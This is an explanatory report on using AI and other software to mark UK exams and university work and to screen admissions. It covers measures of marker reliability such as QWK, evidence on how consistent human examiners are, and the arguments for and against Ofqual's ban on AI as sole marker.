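# Automated marking and admissions with AI in UK education: reliability, error and the case for human review

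## How marks, grades and university offers are decided in the UK, and where software comes in

Automated marking means using software to mark students' answers. The software ranges from a program that looks for the word "oxygen" to a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can read an answer and a mark scheme and return a mark. The practice is older than the current interest in AI. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, notes that essay-scoring software is well established in the TOEFL English test and the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate study. Software can attempt more with language models because a general model needs only a mark scheme and an instruction, whereas earlier systems needed answers that people had already marked.

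Pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take GCSEs at about 16, and many go on to A levels at 18. Universities choose applicants largely on those results, then mark their own students' work towards a degree. Examiners make mistakes and disagree with one another, which is the main reason to think software might do better. But software makes mistakes too, and it is unclear whether it makes fewer than people do, or different ones, and how many a person checking its marks would catch. Some people would let software mark alone, others want a human to mark every answer, and several proposals combine the two. Ofqual's rules do not currently allow software to be the sole marker.

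### A GCSE script from exam hall to grade

Four exam boards offer GCSEs and A levels in England: AQA, Cambridge OCR, Pearson and WJEC, which trades there as Eduqas. Ofqual regulates the boards but has no direct power over schools. Qualifications Wales is the regulator in Wales, and CCEA, which is also an exam board, is the regulator in Northern Ireland. Scotland has its own exams, chiefly National 5s and Highers. A single public body, Qualifications Scotland (the successor to the Scottish Qualifications Authority), sets and marks them and also accredits other bodies' qualifications.

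In summer 2025, more than 1.3 million students in England produced over 17 million exam scripts in 1,430 different question papers (Ofqual, 2025). Examiners fulfilled about 73,000 contracts to mark them, or about 230 scripts per contract, between the exams in May and June and the results in August. Williamson describes this process as an attempt to get the best marking that the time and money allow. It was not designed to give every answer a perfect mark, and there is not enough time or money to mark every script twice.

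Most pupils still write their exams by hand. For most papers, the exam board scans the scripts and examiners mark them on screen. The system often splits a paper into single questions or small groups of questions and sends these to different examiners, so many people mark each student's work.

How much judgement an examiner needs depends on the mark scheme, the written criteria for awarding marks. An objective scheme allows one right answer, and the examiner checks for a match. A points-based scheme lists things worth a mark, and the examiner counts how many appear in the answer. A levels-based scheme describes work at each level, and the examiner picks the description that fits best, then chooses an exact mark within that level. Williamson points out that experts do most of their thinking about an objective question before marking begins, when they write it and decide, for example, which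 misspellings of "oxygen" to accept. But much of the thinking about a long essay happens while the examiner reads it.

Examiners are mostly current or former teachers. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) puts their average experience at 20 years of teaching and ten of examining. They see neither the student's name nor the school's. Before live marking starts, each of them has to mark a sample of real answers to the required standard. Exam boards call this training standardisation. (In the dispute over the 2020 grades the same word meant something quite different, the adjustment of grades to fit an expected distribution.)

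Checks continue during marking. For on-screen marking, most boards use a method called seeding. Senior examiners choose some answers, agree a mark for each, and mix them at random into the live work so that the examiner cannot tell them apart. An examiner who gives a seed a very different mark may have to stop, retrain and pass a further check, and the board may review their earlier marking. For papers marked by hand, the examiner sends samples to someone more senior. Ofqual explains that if the marking is off standard but consistent, the board may adjust the marks. If it is inconsistent, the board stops the examiner and reviews everything they have already marked.

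Exam boards check markers against the definitive mark, which is the mark a senior examiner gives. On an objective question, this is the mark for the right answer. An essay may have a range of legitimate marks, and the definitive mark is one experienced person's choice within that range. Williamson therefore prefers to describe a marker's "agreement" with the senior examiner, and to keep "accuracy" for questions that have a correct mark. The same caution applies to claims that software marks essays accurately.

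Teachers often mark coursework themselves. The exam board then looks at a sample and adjusts the school's marks if it finds them too strict or too generous, a check known as moderation.

Marks are the points given to answers and papers, and a grade is the band into which a student's total falls. When marking is nearly complete, senior examiners compare the year's work with that of earlier years and recommend grade boundaries, using judgement and statistics. An easier paper gets higher boundaries. The exam boards could hardly set boundaries in advance, because they almost never try questions out on students first and rely on students' performance to show how hard the paper was. No grade has a quota (Ofqual, 2026). For GCSE English language and maths, the boards also have evidence from the National Reference Test, which tracks national performance over time.

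The effect of a marking error depends on how close the student is to a grade boundary and whether other students' marks are wrong in the same way. Suppose a grade 5 starts at 120 marks out of 200. A student on 140 who loses two marks to a harsh examiner keeps the same grade, but a student on 121 drops to a 4. If every script in the country were marked two marks too high, the boundary would tend to rise by two marks and hardly anyone's grade would change.

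### University marks and university places

Universities award their own degrees and set their own marking rules, but the rules are similar. Lecturers usually mark essays, exams and projects out of 100. The student's average, normally weighted towards the later years, decides the class of the degree: 70 or more for a first, 60 to 69 for an upper second, 50 to 59 for a lower second and 40 to 49 for a third. In essay subjects few marks fall much below 45 or above 75, so a gap of five marks between two markers matters more than it would if marks were spread across the whole scale.

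University coursework is checked less heavily than a GCSE. A second lecturer may mark the work again, sometimes without seeing the first mark, or may only read a sample to check that the first marker has kept to the standard (universities call this moderation too). An external examiner, an academic from another university, reads samples of marked work and comments on standards across the course, but does not normally change an individual student's mark. Universities do not routinely use seeding. A module may have forty students and one marker, with no senior examiner's definitive mark for any of the essays, so anyone testing software on coursework must first consider how far to trust the lecturer's marks.

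Most applicants for undergraduate courses apply through UCAS, the central admissions service, and those taking A levels usually apply before they sit the exams. The application includes the grades they already hold, the grades their teachers predict, a reference, and a personal statement, which since the 2026 intake has consisted of answers to three set questions. A university that wants the applicant typically makes a conditional offer, such as a place if they get AAB or better at A level. The applicant accepts one offer as their firm choice and may keep another as insurance. The actual grades, released in August, determine whether they have a place, and those without one can look for one through Clearing, the UCAS scheme for filling vacancies. A marking error on one A-level paper can therefore lose a student a university place if it puts them below a grade boundary.

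Predicted grades matter less for Scottish applicants, because many have finished their Highers before they apply. Universities UK's *Fair admissions code of practice* (2022), last updated in October 2025, mentions this difference when it sets out who may receive an unconditional offer. Those eligible include applicants who already hold the required grades and applicants whom the university has properly assessed by interview, audition or portfolio. The code lets admissions staff decide how much weight to give exam results and other signs of potential. They can also make contextual offers, which take account of circumstances such as time in care or eligibility for free school meals. The code asks that only people who are "qualified and trained" make admissions decisions. That passage deals with recruitment agents and franchised courses, but it is just as relevant to applicant screening, the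 use of software to sort, score, shortlist, reject or make offers to applicants.

### Four kinds of automated marking

On-screen marking already depends on software to carry scanned answers to examiners, but that software does not judge the answers. The simplest software that does produce marks follows a written rule, such as one mark for "oxygen" and none for anything else. The rule contains all of the examiners' judgement, and anybody can read it. Williamson distinguishes four kinds of system beyond these rule-based engines.

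| Kind of system | How it arrives at a mark | Can an expert trace the mark? | Same answer, same mark every time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based engine | Measures features that its designers chose, and weights them to match human marks | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network trained on marked answers | Finds its own patterns in answers that people have marked | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuned language model | Starts from a general language model, with further training on marked answers | No | Not necessarily |
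| Language model with a prompt | Applies a mark scheme supplied with the instruction, without training on marked answers | No | Not necessarily |

A feature-based engine might measure the range of vocabulary or the length of the answer, then combine the measurements in a formula. An expert can follow the whole calculation, but that doesn't guarantee a good mark. Including length may bring the engine's marks closer to the examiners' even when length has nothing to do with what the question tests. The designers can see this problem and remove the feature.

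Training a neural network adjusts what may be millions or billions of internal values until its output matches the human marks, and even its designers cannot say how it combines the words of an answer into a 4 or a 5. Ofqual requires marking to take account of all the admissible evidence, but Williamson points out that, without further investigation, nobody could tell whether such a system had disregarded the second half of a student's answer.

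Language models, which are also neural networks, produce text piece by piece by estimating what is likely to come next. They can give the same student's answer a different mark when run again with the same instruction, and researchers have seen outputs vary even at the setting meant to remove chance. The company behind the model may also update it without telling anyone. Asking the model for its reasons is of limited help, because the reasoning it prints may not reflect the process that led to the mark.

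Any system that learns from human marks can copy the markers' prejudices along with their standards. A language model that works only from a prompt avoids that risk, but it carries any biases in its original training text, and users usually know little about that text.

For GCSEs, the prompted model has a large practical advantage because it does not need marked answers to the new questions before it can start. Boards write new questions for each exam series and generally do not reuse them, so examiners would have to mark a batch of answers before the other kinds of system could learn from it. However, research on essay scoring up to 2025 found that systems trained on a particular question still tended to do better than general-purpose ones. All four kinds also need typed text, so another program would have to read handwritten scripts first, and its misreadings would affect the marks. Williamson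 treats how well a given system marks as an empirical question for all four kinds.

Staff in universities and vocational courses are already trying these tools. Queen Mary University of London's *AI for marking* advises staff to keep rule-based systems for quizzes, coding tests and numerical problems, and to use language models to support the marker. Jisc's *EduMark AI* (2025) describes London South Bank University's marking and feedback tool and warns that results may vary by discipline and type of assessment. The tool's developers chose ChatGPT after pilots across several modules. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence* sets requirements for colleges and training centres that use AI to help mark their own students' work, and leaves the assessor fully accountable for the mark.

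In school exams, AI could have a narrower role in monitoring examiners. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss 'signals anxiety' to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reported in January 2026 that Sir Ian Bauckham, the chief regulator, had told MPs that AI could detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking. By July he was saying that AI was already cutting costs and increasing accuracy in the qualification system. He was less positive about using AI to do the marking. Dyson (2026), in *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, quotes him calling it "not actually as good as you might think".

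### Random and systematic error

Random error varies from script to script and partly cancels out over many answers. An examiner who hesitates between a 4 and a 5 and gives the 4, but would have given the 5 on another morning, makes a random error. So does a language model that returns a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next for the same answer. Systematic error pushes the same kind of script in the same direction every time. For example, an examiner might always take a mark off for clumsy prose when the mark scheme does not ask for good prose, and software that has learned to do the same makes the same systematic error.

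Random and systematic errors add up differently. If a paper has 25 answers and each mark has an independent random error of typically one mark (a standard deviation of 1), some errors raise the total and others lower it, so they partly cancel. The typical error in the total grows with the square root of the number of answers, and here it is √25, or 5 marks. If each answer instead loses one mark for the same reason, the total is 25 marks too low.

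Splitting a paper among many examiners limits the effect of a harsh one, who marks only part of a student's work, and a lenient one may mark the rest. If a single piece of software marks every answer, no other marker can offset its harshness or leniency. But systematic error is easier to correct once found, which is why a board can adjust the marks of a consistently severe examiner but has to review the work of an erratic one.

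Parents and students tolerate random error more readily than bias, according to the assessment researcher Paul Newton, whom Williamson cites. Newton reasons that exams exist to replace bribery and family connections as ways of handing out opportunities. An error that looks like prejudice undermines that purpose, whereas bad luck over which examiner marks a paper favours nobody in particular.

### Measuring agreement: quadratic weighted kappa

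Studies of marking need a number for how closely two markers agree. The obvious one is the share of answers on which they give the same mark, but it counts a gap of one mark and a gap of five as equally bad. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalises large gaps more than small ones. It is 1 for identical marks and 0 for the level of agreement to expect by chance, and it can fall below 0. One way to write it is:

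QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the two marks on the same script) ÷ (average squared gap when every mark from one marker meets every mark from the other)

Suppose Anna and Ben mark the same five scripts, each out of 6. Anna gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and Ben gives 1, 3, 3, 4 and 4. They differ by one mark on two scripts, so the squared gaps are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.4. The chance figure comes from comparing each of Anna's marks with each of Ben's, which makes 25 pairs. The squared gaps across these pairs total 80, an average of 3.2. QWK is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 3.2, or 0.875.

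Three more markers, all compared with Anna, bring out what the figure picks up and what it misses.

| Marker | Marks on the five scripts | Same mark as Anna | QWK with Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | – | – |
| Ben | 1, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3 of 5 | 0.875 |
| Carol | 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 | 4 of 5 | 0.75 |
| Dev | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Ewan | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 3 of 5 | 0.86 |

Carol matches Anna more often than Ben does, but her QWK is lower because her one disagreement is a gap of two marks, which counts four times as much as a gap of one when squared. Dev always gives exactly one mark more than Anna, a purely systematic error, yet his QWK is higher than Carol's. Ewan marks the weakest script too high and the strongest too low, a pattern called compression, in which marks bunch in the middle. QWK alone barely distinguishes him from Ben.

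QWK also depends on which scripts the markers get. If Anna gives five middling scripts 2, 3, 3, 4 and 3, and Ben gives them 2, 4, 3, 4 and 2, they again differ by one mark on two scripts. But QWK drops to 0.67, because marks that lie close together would show small gaps by chance anyway. A QWK from very mixed GCSE answers is therefore not directly comparable with one from similar undergraduate essays.

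ETS, the American testing organisation, sets no general threshold for QWK or similar measures in its guidance, which Williamson summarises, and expects test designers to justify one for each assessment. It also warns that disagreement between two examiners reflects their individual quirks, while disagreement between an examiner and software reflects the examiner's quirks and possibly a systematic difference between human and software marking. To separate these effects, somebody has to look at which scripts the software got wrong and in which direction.

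## The case for letting software mark

Supporters of automated marking start with the weaknesses of human marking. Two competent examiners can give the same essay different marks, so a student's result depends on which examiner receives it. Examiners also get tired. A single program could mark every script in the country to the same standard without tiring, quickly and at low cost. Supporters therefore argue that rejecting automated marking means choosing to keep avoidable errors.

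Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), who all work for the education technology company Medly AI, make the commercial case for automated marking in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*. They write that manual assessment "imposes a heavy workload on teachers" and present language models as "cost-effective automated marking solutions". In their test on GCSE mock answers, the best models' marks agreed with examiners' marks more closely than two examiners' marks agreed with each other. Even so, they conclude only that the models work as "a reliable second marker", which would work alongside a first.

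Software already marks many simple answers. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016) collected about 66.7 million marked items from the four exam boards in England for *Marking consistency metrics*, a study for Ofqual. Computers had marked 54.5 million of them, mostly multiple-choice questions and others with one-word or other objective answers. The researchers found no case in which the final mark differed from the computer's first one. On questions like these the software only checks for a match, and the two marks would have agreed even if an answer key had been wrong. Supporters can still fairly ask why software should not mark other kinds of question too.

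### How often a senior examiner would give a different grade

The best evidence on human marking comes from the exam boards' own checks. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used these checks to estimate a student's chance of getting the "definitive" grade, the one that a senior examiner's marks would have produced. Their 2016 study looked mainly at single exam papers. Their 2018 update covered whole GCSEs, AS levels (usually taken a year before A levels) and A levels for the first time.

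The 2018 data came from 16.4 million occasions in summer 2017 when an examiner marked an answer that also received an independent mark. In about 16.2 million of these, the answer was a seed, one of the pre-marked answers that boards mix into live marking. In the rest, two examiners marked the same answer without seeing each other's marks.

For each question, the researchers measured the gap between the examiner's mark and the definitive mark, then calculated the average and standard deviation of these gaps. They added the averages to estimate how harsh or generous the marking of a whole qualification was. To estimate how much the total error varied, they added the variances (the squares of the standard deviations), assuming that errors on different questions were independent. They then treated a student's possible total marks as a bell curve and calculated how much of it fell inside the right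 grade, which gave the student's chance of receiving that grade. The published figure is the average of this chance over all the students, based on the actual distribution of marks.

Suppose a grade 5 runs from 120 to 134 marks, and marking errors average zero with a standard deviation of 4 marks. A student who deserves 127, the middle of the grade, has about a 94% chance of getting the 5. A student who deserves exactly 120 has only slightly better than an even chance. If the standard deviation were 8 marks, the student who deserves 127 would have only about a 65% chance. Wider grades would help both students even if the marking didn't improve.

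Small marking disagreements can affect grades even in subjects with clear answers. In 2015, examiners gave exactly the definitive mark to about 95% of the 2.2 million physics seeds in the 2016 study. Yet the estimated chance of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 across the 18 physics specifications that Rhead and colleagues examined.

The differences between subjects are much larger. The single-paper figures below come from the 2018 study. The whole-qualification figures come from that study and Ofqual's *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don’t …yet* (2019), except those for economics, which come from a published reading of the 2018 study's chart.

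| Subject | Average chance of the definitive grade on one paper | Chance for the whole qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Economics | 0.58 | about 0.74 |
| English language | 0.52 | 0.55 to 0.6 |
| English literature | 0.51 | 0.55 to 0.6 |
| History | 0.51 | 0.55 to 0.6 |
| English language and literature (combined) | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Chemistry papers averaged 0.86, physics 0.81, biology 0.79, German and Spanish 0.78, and French 0.74. Computer science, physical education, psychology, religious studies and geography averaged between 0.60 and 0.66, sociology 0.57 and business studies 0.51. Averages were mostly lower in subjects with more essay writing. Whole qualifications do better than single papers because some errors cancel out and the grades span more marks.

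The choice of papers and method also affects the figures. According to Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers*, French averaged about 0.95 in the 2016 study. French examiners are unlikely to have become so much worse in two years. The 2018 study covered different papers and used real mark distributions instead of simulated ones.

Rhead and colleagues also had to assume that the seeds were typical answers. The figures make marking look worse than it is if boards choose awkward answers to test their examiners, and better than it is if examiners recognise a seed and remember its mark. The researchers counted computer-marked questions as perfectly accurate and had to leave out qualifications with coursework.

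In seven subjects, agreement between examiners on six-mark questions was stable from 2013 to 2017. It was also roughly in line with published studies from other countries, in which examiners gave the same mark between 46% and 75% of the time. In every qualification, the chance of getting either the definitive grade or the one next to it was above 0.95. Examiners are rarely far out, but in essay subjects a student's grade depends a good deal on who marks the paper.

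### Is one grade in four wrong?

The best-known summary of these figures is that one exam grade in four is wrong. It comes from *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, a 2019 article by the consultant Dennis Sherwood for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. Sherwood read each subject's figure from the chart in the 2018 study and calculated an average, weighted by the number of students, of about 75%. He concluded that about 200,000 A-level grades and more than 1.3 million GCSE grades from summer 2018 were wrong. He estimated that only about 20 in every 100 students taking A levels in English language, English literature and history would receive the right grade in all three.

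Nearly all of the study's data came from seeds, and Ofqual's researchers built up the grades question by question, so it was not the blind re-marking of whole year groups that Sherwood describes. His calculation also depends on subjects outside the study, although he points out that the average would reach only about 82% even if all those subjects were as reliable as maths.

After the Sunday Times took up the one-in-four claim, Ofqual's *Response to Sunday Times story about A level grades* (2019) called the newspaper's account a fundamental misrepresentation. Ofqual argues that an essay may have no single right mark. If an answer falls between "clear knowledge" and "detailed knowledge" in the mark scheme, one examiner may reasonably give it 7 and another 8. When a grade boundary lies between the two totals, both grades are legitimate. HEPI's *How reliable are exam grades?* makes a similar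 case. It calls the claim "a gross misunderstanding" because the definitive mark, which boards use to check examiners, is only a stand-in for a correct mark.

Ofqual is right that a different grade is not always a wrong one. Rhead and colleagues accept that their probabilities would be somewhat higher if they could count every legitimate mark, but the boards record only one for each seed, so nobody knows how much higher. Sherwood's figure is best read as a rough estimate of how often a senior examiner would have awarded a different grade. A different grade is still a serious problem for a student who needed the one the senior examiner would have given. In August 2026, The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* attributed those resits to who had marked the paper. Tes noted of the 2018 figures that inconsistent marking also helps some students, who get a 4 when they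 arguably should have got a 3.

### Few grades change after a review

Far fewer grades change when schools challenge them. Jo Saxton, then Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs in October 2022 that this was "a key piece of evidence that exam grades are right". Sherwood's *HEPI Christmas Quiz* (2022) put the number of grades changed in England that summer at 53,765, or 0.9% of the total. In Wales, 1.4% of GCSE grades were challenged in summer 2025 and 0.3% changed, according to Qualifications Wales' *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025).

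In summer 2025, 97.1% of marks in England were not reviewed. Using Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), Sherwood calculated that 38.8% of that summer's marking reviews found and corrected an error. For AS and A levels, the figure was 44.3%.

Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often examiners mark incorrectly. Students cannot request a review themselves. Schools decide which results to challenge, and they have most reason to do so when a mark looks odd or falls just short of a grade boundary. The 38.8% therefore cannot be applied to results that schools did not challenge. The small share of all grades that change is also a poor guide, because most marks are never reviewed and reviewers are not allowed to replace one legitimate mark with another, even if it would raise the student's grade.

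### University markers disagree too

No regulator publishes comparable figures for university marking, and much of the research is old. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), a study of software at three UK universities, uses earlier results as a human benchmark. Dracup (1997) found correlations between first and second markers of 0.47 to 0.93 on the compulsory units of a UK psychology degree, and lower correlations on optional units. Laming (1990) reported correlations of 0.47 to 0.72 between pairs of markers who graded university exam answers blind.

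A correlation of 1 means that two markers' marks rise exactly in step, and 0 means that there is no such relationship. At 0.47, one marker's marks account for about a fifth of the variation in the other's, and at 0.93 they account for most of it. The correlation does not change if one marker is uniformly harsher than the other.

These results support the claim that a student's mark can depend heavily on the marker, at least on some courses. They cannot show how often students receive the wrong degree class, because a degree average combines many pieces of work, and second marking or moderation may settle a disagreement between markers before the student sees the mark.

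### Cost, workload and the supply of examiners

Fox and colleagues put the list price of marking 1,000 student papers at between $1 and $120, depending on the model. At those prices, marking all 17 million scripts from summer 2025 would cost between $17,000 and about $2 million, if each took no more computing than one of the company's mock papers. These figures exclude scanning, security, technical support, reviews and the senior examiners needed to check the results. Even so, a board could afford the computing to mark every script several times.

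The workload argument is strongest for the marking teachers do in term time. Marking mock exams and practice essays takes up their evenings, and students learn less from work that is marked late or not at all. Universities have a similar problem. Corsi and colleagues describe assessing student writing as one of higher education's "most resource-intensive activities".

A shortage of examiners is a weaker argument for using software to mark national exams. Ofqual reported that exam boards needed 63,000 examiners in summer 2018. Finding enough every year is a large task, but the boards still manage it. Ofqual's *chief regulators report 8 october 2025* (2025) records that they finished marking on time in summer 2025 and had raised no concerns about their capacity to carry out reviews. Examining also trains teachers, and they would lose that training if software took over. Ofqual says that teachers'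 most common reason for becoming examiners is to learn how assessment works so that they can prepare their own students better.

### Human error does not prove that software is better

Examiners disagree about marks, often by enough to change a grade, but this does not show that software would make fewer errors. Supporters are right that software should be compared with real examiners, since nobody expects people to mark perfectly. They still have to make that comparison, and consistency alone would not show that software marks better, because a program that gave every essay 12 out of 30 would be perfectly consistent.

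Software is hardest to compare with human examiners in the subjects where it could improve marking most. In maths, the correct mark is usually clear, so researchers can tell whether a program is right, but examiners already award the definitive grade 96% of the time. English and history have much more room for improvement, but a program that moves closer to the definitive mark in those subjects may only have learned one senior examiner's preferences. It would still be worthwhile for students' marks to depend less on which examiner they happened to get, but the program would be applying one legitimate view of an essay to everybody.

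A software company could not simply measure its program's error on each question and put the results into Ofqual's formula, because the formula treats those errors as independent. That is reasonable when different examiners mark the questions, but a single program might give a student too few marks on every answer because of their style. Researchers would therefore need to test the program on complete sets of one student's work.

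Some wrong grades are not the marker's fault. Ofqual fined Cambridge OCR £270,000 after errors in its summer 2025 physics papers and mark schemes. Ofqual said 37 students had their grades raised after results day, 33 because of a faulty exam paper and four because of a faulty mark scheme. Software that followed the same mark scheme would have made the same mistake. A student's result also depends on which topics come up and how well they slept the night before.

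There are other ways to reduce the harm from inconsistent marking. More multiple-choice questions would make examiners agree more often, but such questions are a poor test of whether a student can build an argument. Supporters of software might well use Sherwood's figures, but he does not blame careless examiners or propose replacing them. He wants certificates to show a student's mark with a margin of uncertainty, such as 54 plus or minus 4, instead of a grade. Ofqual considered similar ideas before it reformed GCSEs, but 84% of respondents to its 2013 consultation wanted to keep grades.

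## The case for requiring a human marker

Ofqual's rules require a human marker because they define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", using set criteria to judge the level a student has reached. These rules, the General Conditions of Recognition, bind the roughly 240 awarding organisations that issue regulated qualifications in England, including the four exam boards. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, quotes the definition and explains that AI marking alone does not meet it. The rule also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

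Read literally, the definition would also exclude the computers that already mark multiple-choice questions. Ofqual's (2024) policy paper on AI avoids this by not counting such programs as AI, because human experts set their marking rules and the programs cannot go beyond them. This reasoning works for an answer key, but how it applies to an older essay-scoring engine is less clear, because the engine uses a fixed formula with weights derived from marked answers.

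The word "sole" is also open to interpretation. Williamson cites a legal view that software is still the decision-maker if a person approves its decisions without challenging them. She leaves open how much human involvement would satisfy the regulator.

### Ofqual's position since 2023

Jo Saxton, Ofqual's chief regulator at the time, said in 2023 that it would not "allow" AI to be the only marker of students' work, as Schools Week later recalled. In September that year, Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations to confirm that using AI as the only marker would break its rules. In December it was slightly less strict about using AI as the only invigilator of a remote exam, saying this was unlikely to comply.

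The April 2024 policy gave two reasons for the ban on sole marking by AI. Ofqual's rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and AI might also make marking unfair through bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Better evidence could resolve the concern about unfairness, and Ofqual said it would need more evidence before it could be assured that sole marking was appropriate. But the requirement for human judgement would still rule out sole marking by AI, however accurate it proved to be.

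In January 2026 Sir Ian Bauckham told MPs that AI was not "yet ready" to mark alone because it still made mistakes and was hard to challenge. Ofqual published Williamson's working paper the same week, and an accompanying blog post, *Using AI in marking* (2026), describes AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". In July, Dyson reported Bauckham as saying that AI "makes mistakes, it hallucinates, and it reflects biases", and that it can go beyond the rules people set for it in cases they did not anticipate. Bauckham wanted legislation to make clear what AI may and may not do.

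Ofqual updated its policy paper on 16 July 2026. The new summary adds a mention of productivity and growth, but Ofqual did not loosen its rule on marking. It announced that "our regulatory approach remains the same", a statement reproduced in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* by BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children. That autumn Bauckham turned to students' own use of AI. He gave a speech in October, covered in Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (2026), and in November he wrote to awarding organisations about AI in coursework and the misuse of wearable technology.

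### Wales, Northern Ireland and Scotland

Ofqual's rule applies only in England. Awarding bodies in Wales have a legal duty to meet the Standard Conditions set by Qualifications Wales, the regulator there. Its *Our updated position statement on artificial intelligence* notes Ofqual's ban on AI as a sole marker and reports that the people it consulted wanted human checks on AI's judgements. In Northern Ireland, awarding organisations answer to CCEA's regulatory arm. In its 2024 paper, Ofqual says it works closely with both regulators on AI because many awarding organisations operate in more than one country, but warns that the requirements may differ. WJEC, for instance, answers to Ofqual for its Eduqas papers and to Qualifications Wales for the papers it sets in Wales. Ofqual's definition of an assessor has no force in Scotland, which has its own exam system.

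### Marking as academic judgement

Williamson's working paper contains the fullest defence of human marking and many of the objections to it. She uses "judgement" in its ordinary sense, which implies deliberation, and describes academic judgement as thinking about the product of someone else's thinking. On this view, current software calculates a mark without judging anything, even when its mark matches the examiner's.

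The argument is weak where an examiner only has to match a one-word answer to the mark scheme, because, as Williamson accepts, most of the judgement came earlier. Suto and Greatorex, whose research she cites, found that examiners also scan an answer for a particular element, evaluate its meaning, or scrutinise it closely. Even on the same question, an examiner may be able to match a strong answer that follows the mark scheme but have to think harder about a long or unexpected one. A board therefore could not safely decide from the question alone which answers need a human marker.

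If "judgement" simply means human thought, no improvement in software could refute the argument, but the argument also gives students no reason to expect a more accurate mark from a person. A more practical version is that examiners can rely on their understanding of what they read when an answer surprises them. Williamson describes a study in which an AI system found good routes through New York but did much worse once the researchers added detours, because it had not built a working map of the streets. Marking software could have the same weakness when a student reaches a good answer in an unusual way.

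This version of the argument would lose force if software marked unusual answers as well as examiners do, which researchers can test. Much of the evidence Williamson cites comes from GPT-4 or earlier systems, and the tests need repeating on newer ones. The frameworks she recommends for evaluating automated marking do not require software to understand answers as a human would. She also quotes Bennett and Zhang, who in 2015 wanted people involved in scoring because computers could not understand what they read, but who made an exception for systems with broad evidence to justify using them without human markers.

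### Marks that nobody can explain

A student who gets 4 out of 6 may want to know what was missing. Bauckham (2026), in *Ofqual boss*, an article for Tes, argues that the opacity of language models makes that question harder to answer and marks harder to challenge. If an exam board found a wrong mark and could not explain it, it would not know which other scripts had the same problem, and Williamson asks whether it would have to re-mark them all by hand.

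Williamson acknowledges that human examiners, like people in general, cannot give a complete and faithful account of how they reach decisions either, and that they rely partly on rules of thumb and a learned sense of what each level looks like. She cites Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard of transparency. She also cites the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who replies that institutions exist to make up for the limits of individual minds. Courts, for example, have procedures to limit the effect of a judge's bias, and exam boards similarly train and monitor their examiners.

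Maclure's reply is less persuasive for marking than for courts. Exam boards check examiners by mixing pre-marked answers into their work, which tests their marks but not their reasoning, and boards could check software the same way. But a good result would be weaker evidence of how software will mark other answers than of how an examiner will, because language models can respond differently to changes that a person would consider trivial, such as replacing a word with a synonym.

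The argument also applies only to opaque systems, since experts can trace how a feature-based engine reaches its marks. Ferrara and Qunbar, also cited in the working paper, would accept a partly opaque system if it marked at least as accurately as people and if significant parts of its method were explainable and relevant to what the exam tests. Williamson points out that nobody has settled what "significant" or "explainable" means.

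More accurate software would leave fewer marks to dispute, but students who dispute a mark would still need an explanation. A human reviewer could read the answer and justify a new mark from the mark scheme, whether a person or a program gave the original. The need for explanations is therefore a better argument for human reviews than for having a person mark every script.

### Qualifications as a social contract

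Baird and colleagues, whom Williamson cites, describe exams as an implied contract in which students take a standardised test on the promise that employers and universities will value the result. Like a currency, a qualification depends on public confidence. Long practice has also led students to expect that experts who understand their work will mark it. Bauckham argues that even a "technically perfect" system would fail if people did not understand how it worked or who was responsible when it went wrong.

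This argument depends on public opinion rather than on software making mistakes, so better accuracy would not defeat it. However, the working paper has little direct evidence about public attitudes to exam marking. In the general surveys it cites, people's views of AI vary with the context, the perceived usefulness and the risks. Williamson mentions the reaction to the 2020 grades as a warning, although the algorithm used that year did not mark any answers.

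An exam board could also change students' expectations by telling them before a course starts that software will mark the final paper. Students might object, but they could no longer say they had been promised an examiner. The contract also includes a fair result, and judging by the 2018 estimates for essay subjects, human marking does not always provide one.

Bauckham wants a "cast-iron assurance" that any innovation will maintain trust. The e-Assessment Association, a professional body whose members include technology providers, replies in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that human markers tire and their standards drift, and that nobody should expect AI to be perfect. It proposes asking instead whether AI makes assessment more accurate and fairer. That is a more reasonable test, but the association's main example does not support letting software mark alone. In that project, AI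 agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, and people reviewed those it marked with low confidence.

### Public tolerance of random error

If Paul Newton is right that the public tolerates random error more readily than bias, software could make fewer mistakes than examiners and still be less acceptable.

Suppose 20 in every 100 students speak English as an additional language. Examiners give 20 of the 100 a wrong grade, with the errors spread evenly. Software gives only 10 a wrong grade, but all 10 speak English as an additional language. Although the software halves the number of wrong grades overall, it is not a straightforward improvement, because it raises the risk for those students from one in five to one in two.

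Newton's claim is a good reason to check who suffers from software's errors, but it does not show that people are less biased. Examiners can be systematically unfair too. His explanation also concerns errors that look like prejudice or malpractice, so it applies less to a program that marks everyone slightly harshly, which grade boundaries could largely correct. It is also unclear how much random error the public accepts. Newspapers have treated it as a scandal that grades depend on which examiner marks the work, and random errors can also deprive students of university places.

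More accurate software would defeat this argument only if it were accurate for each group of students, not just on average.

### Losing examiners' expertise

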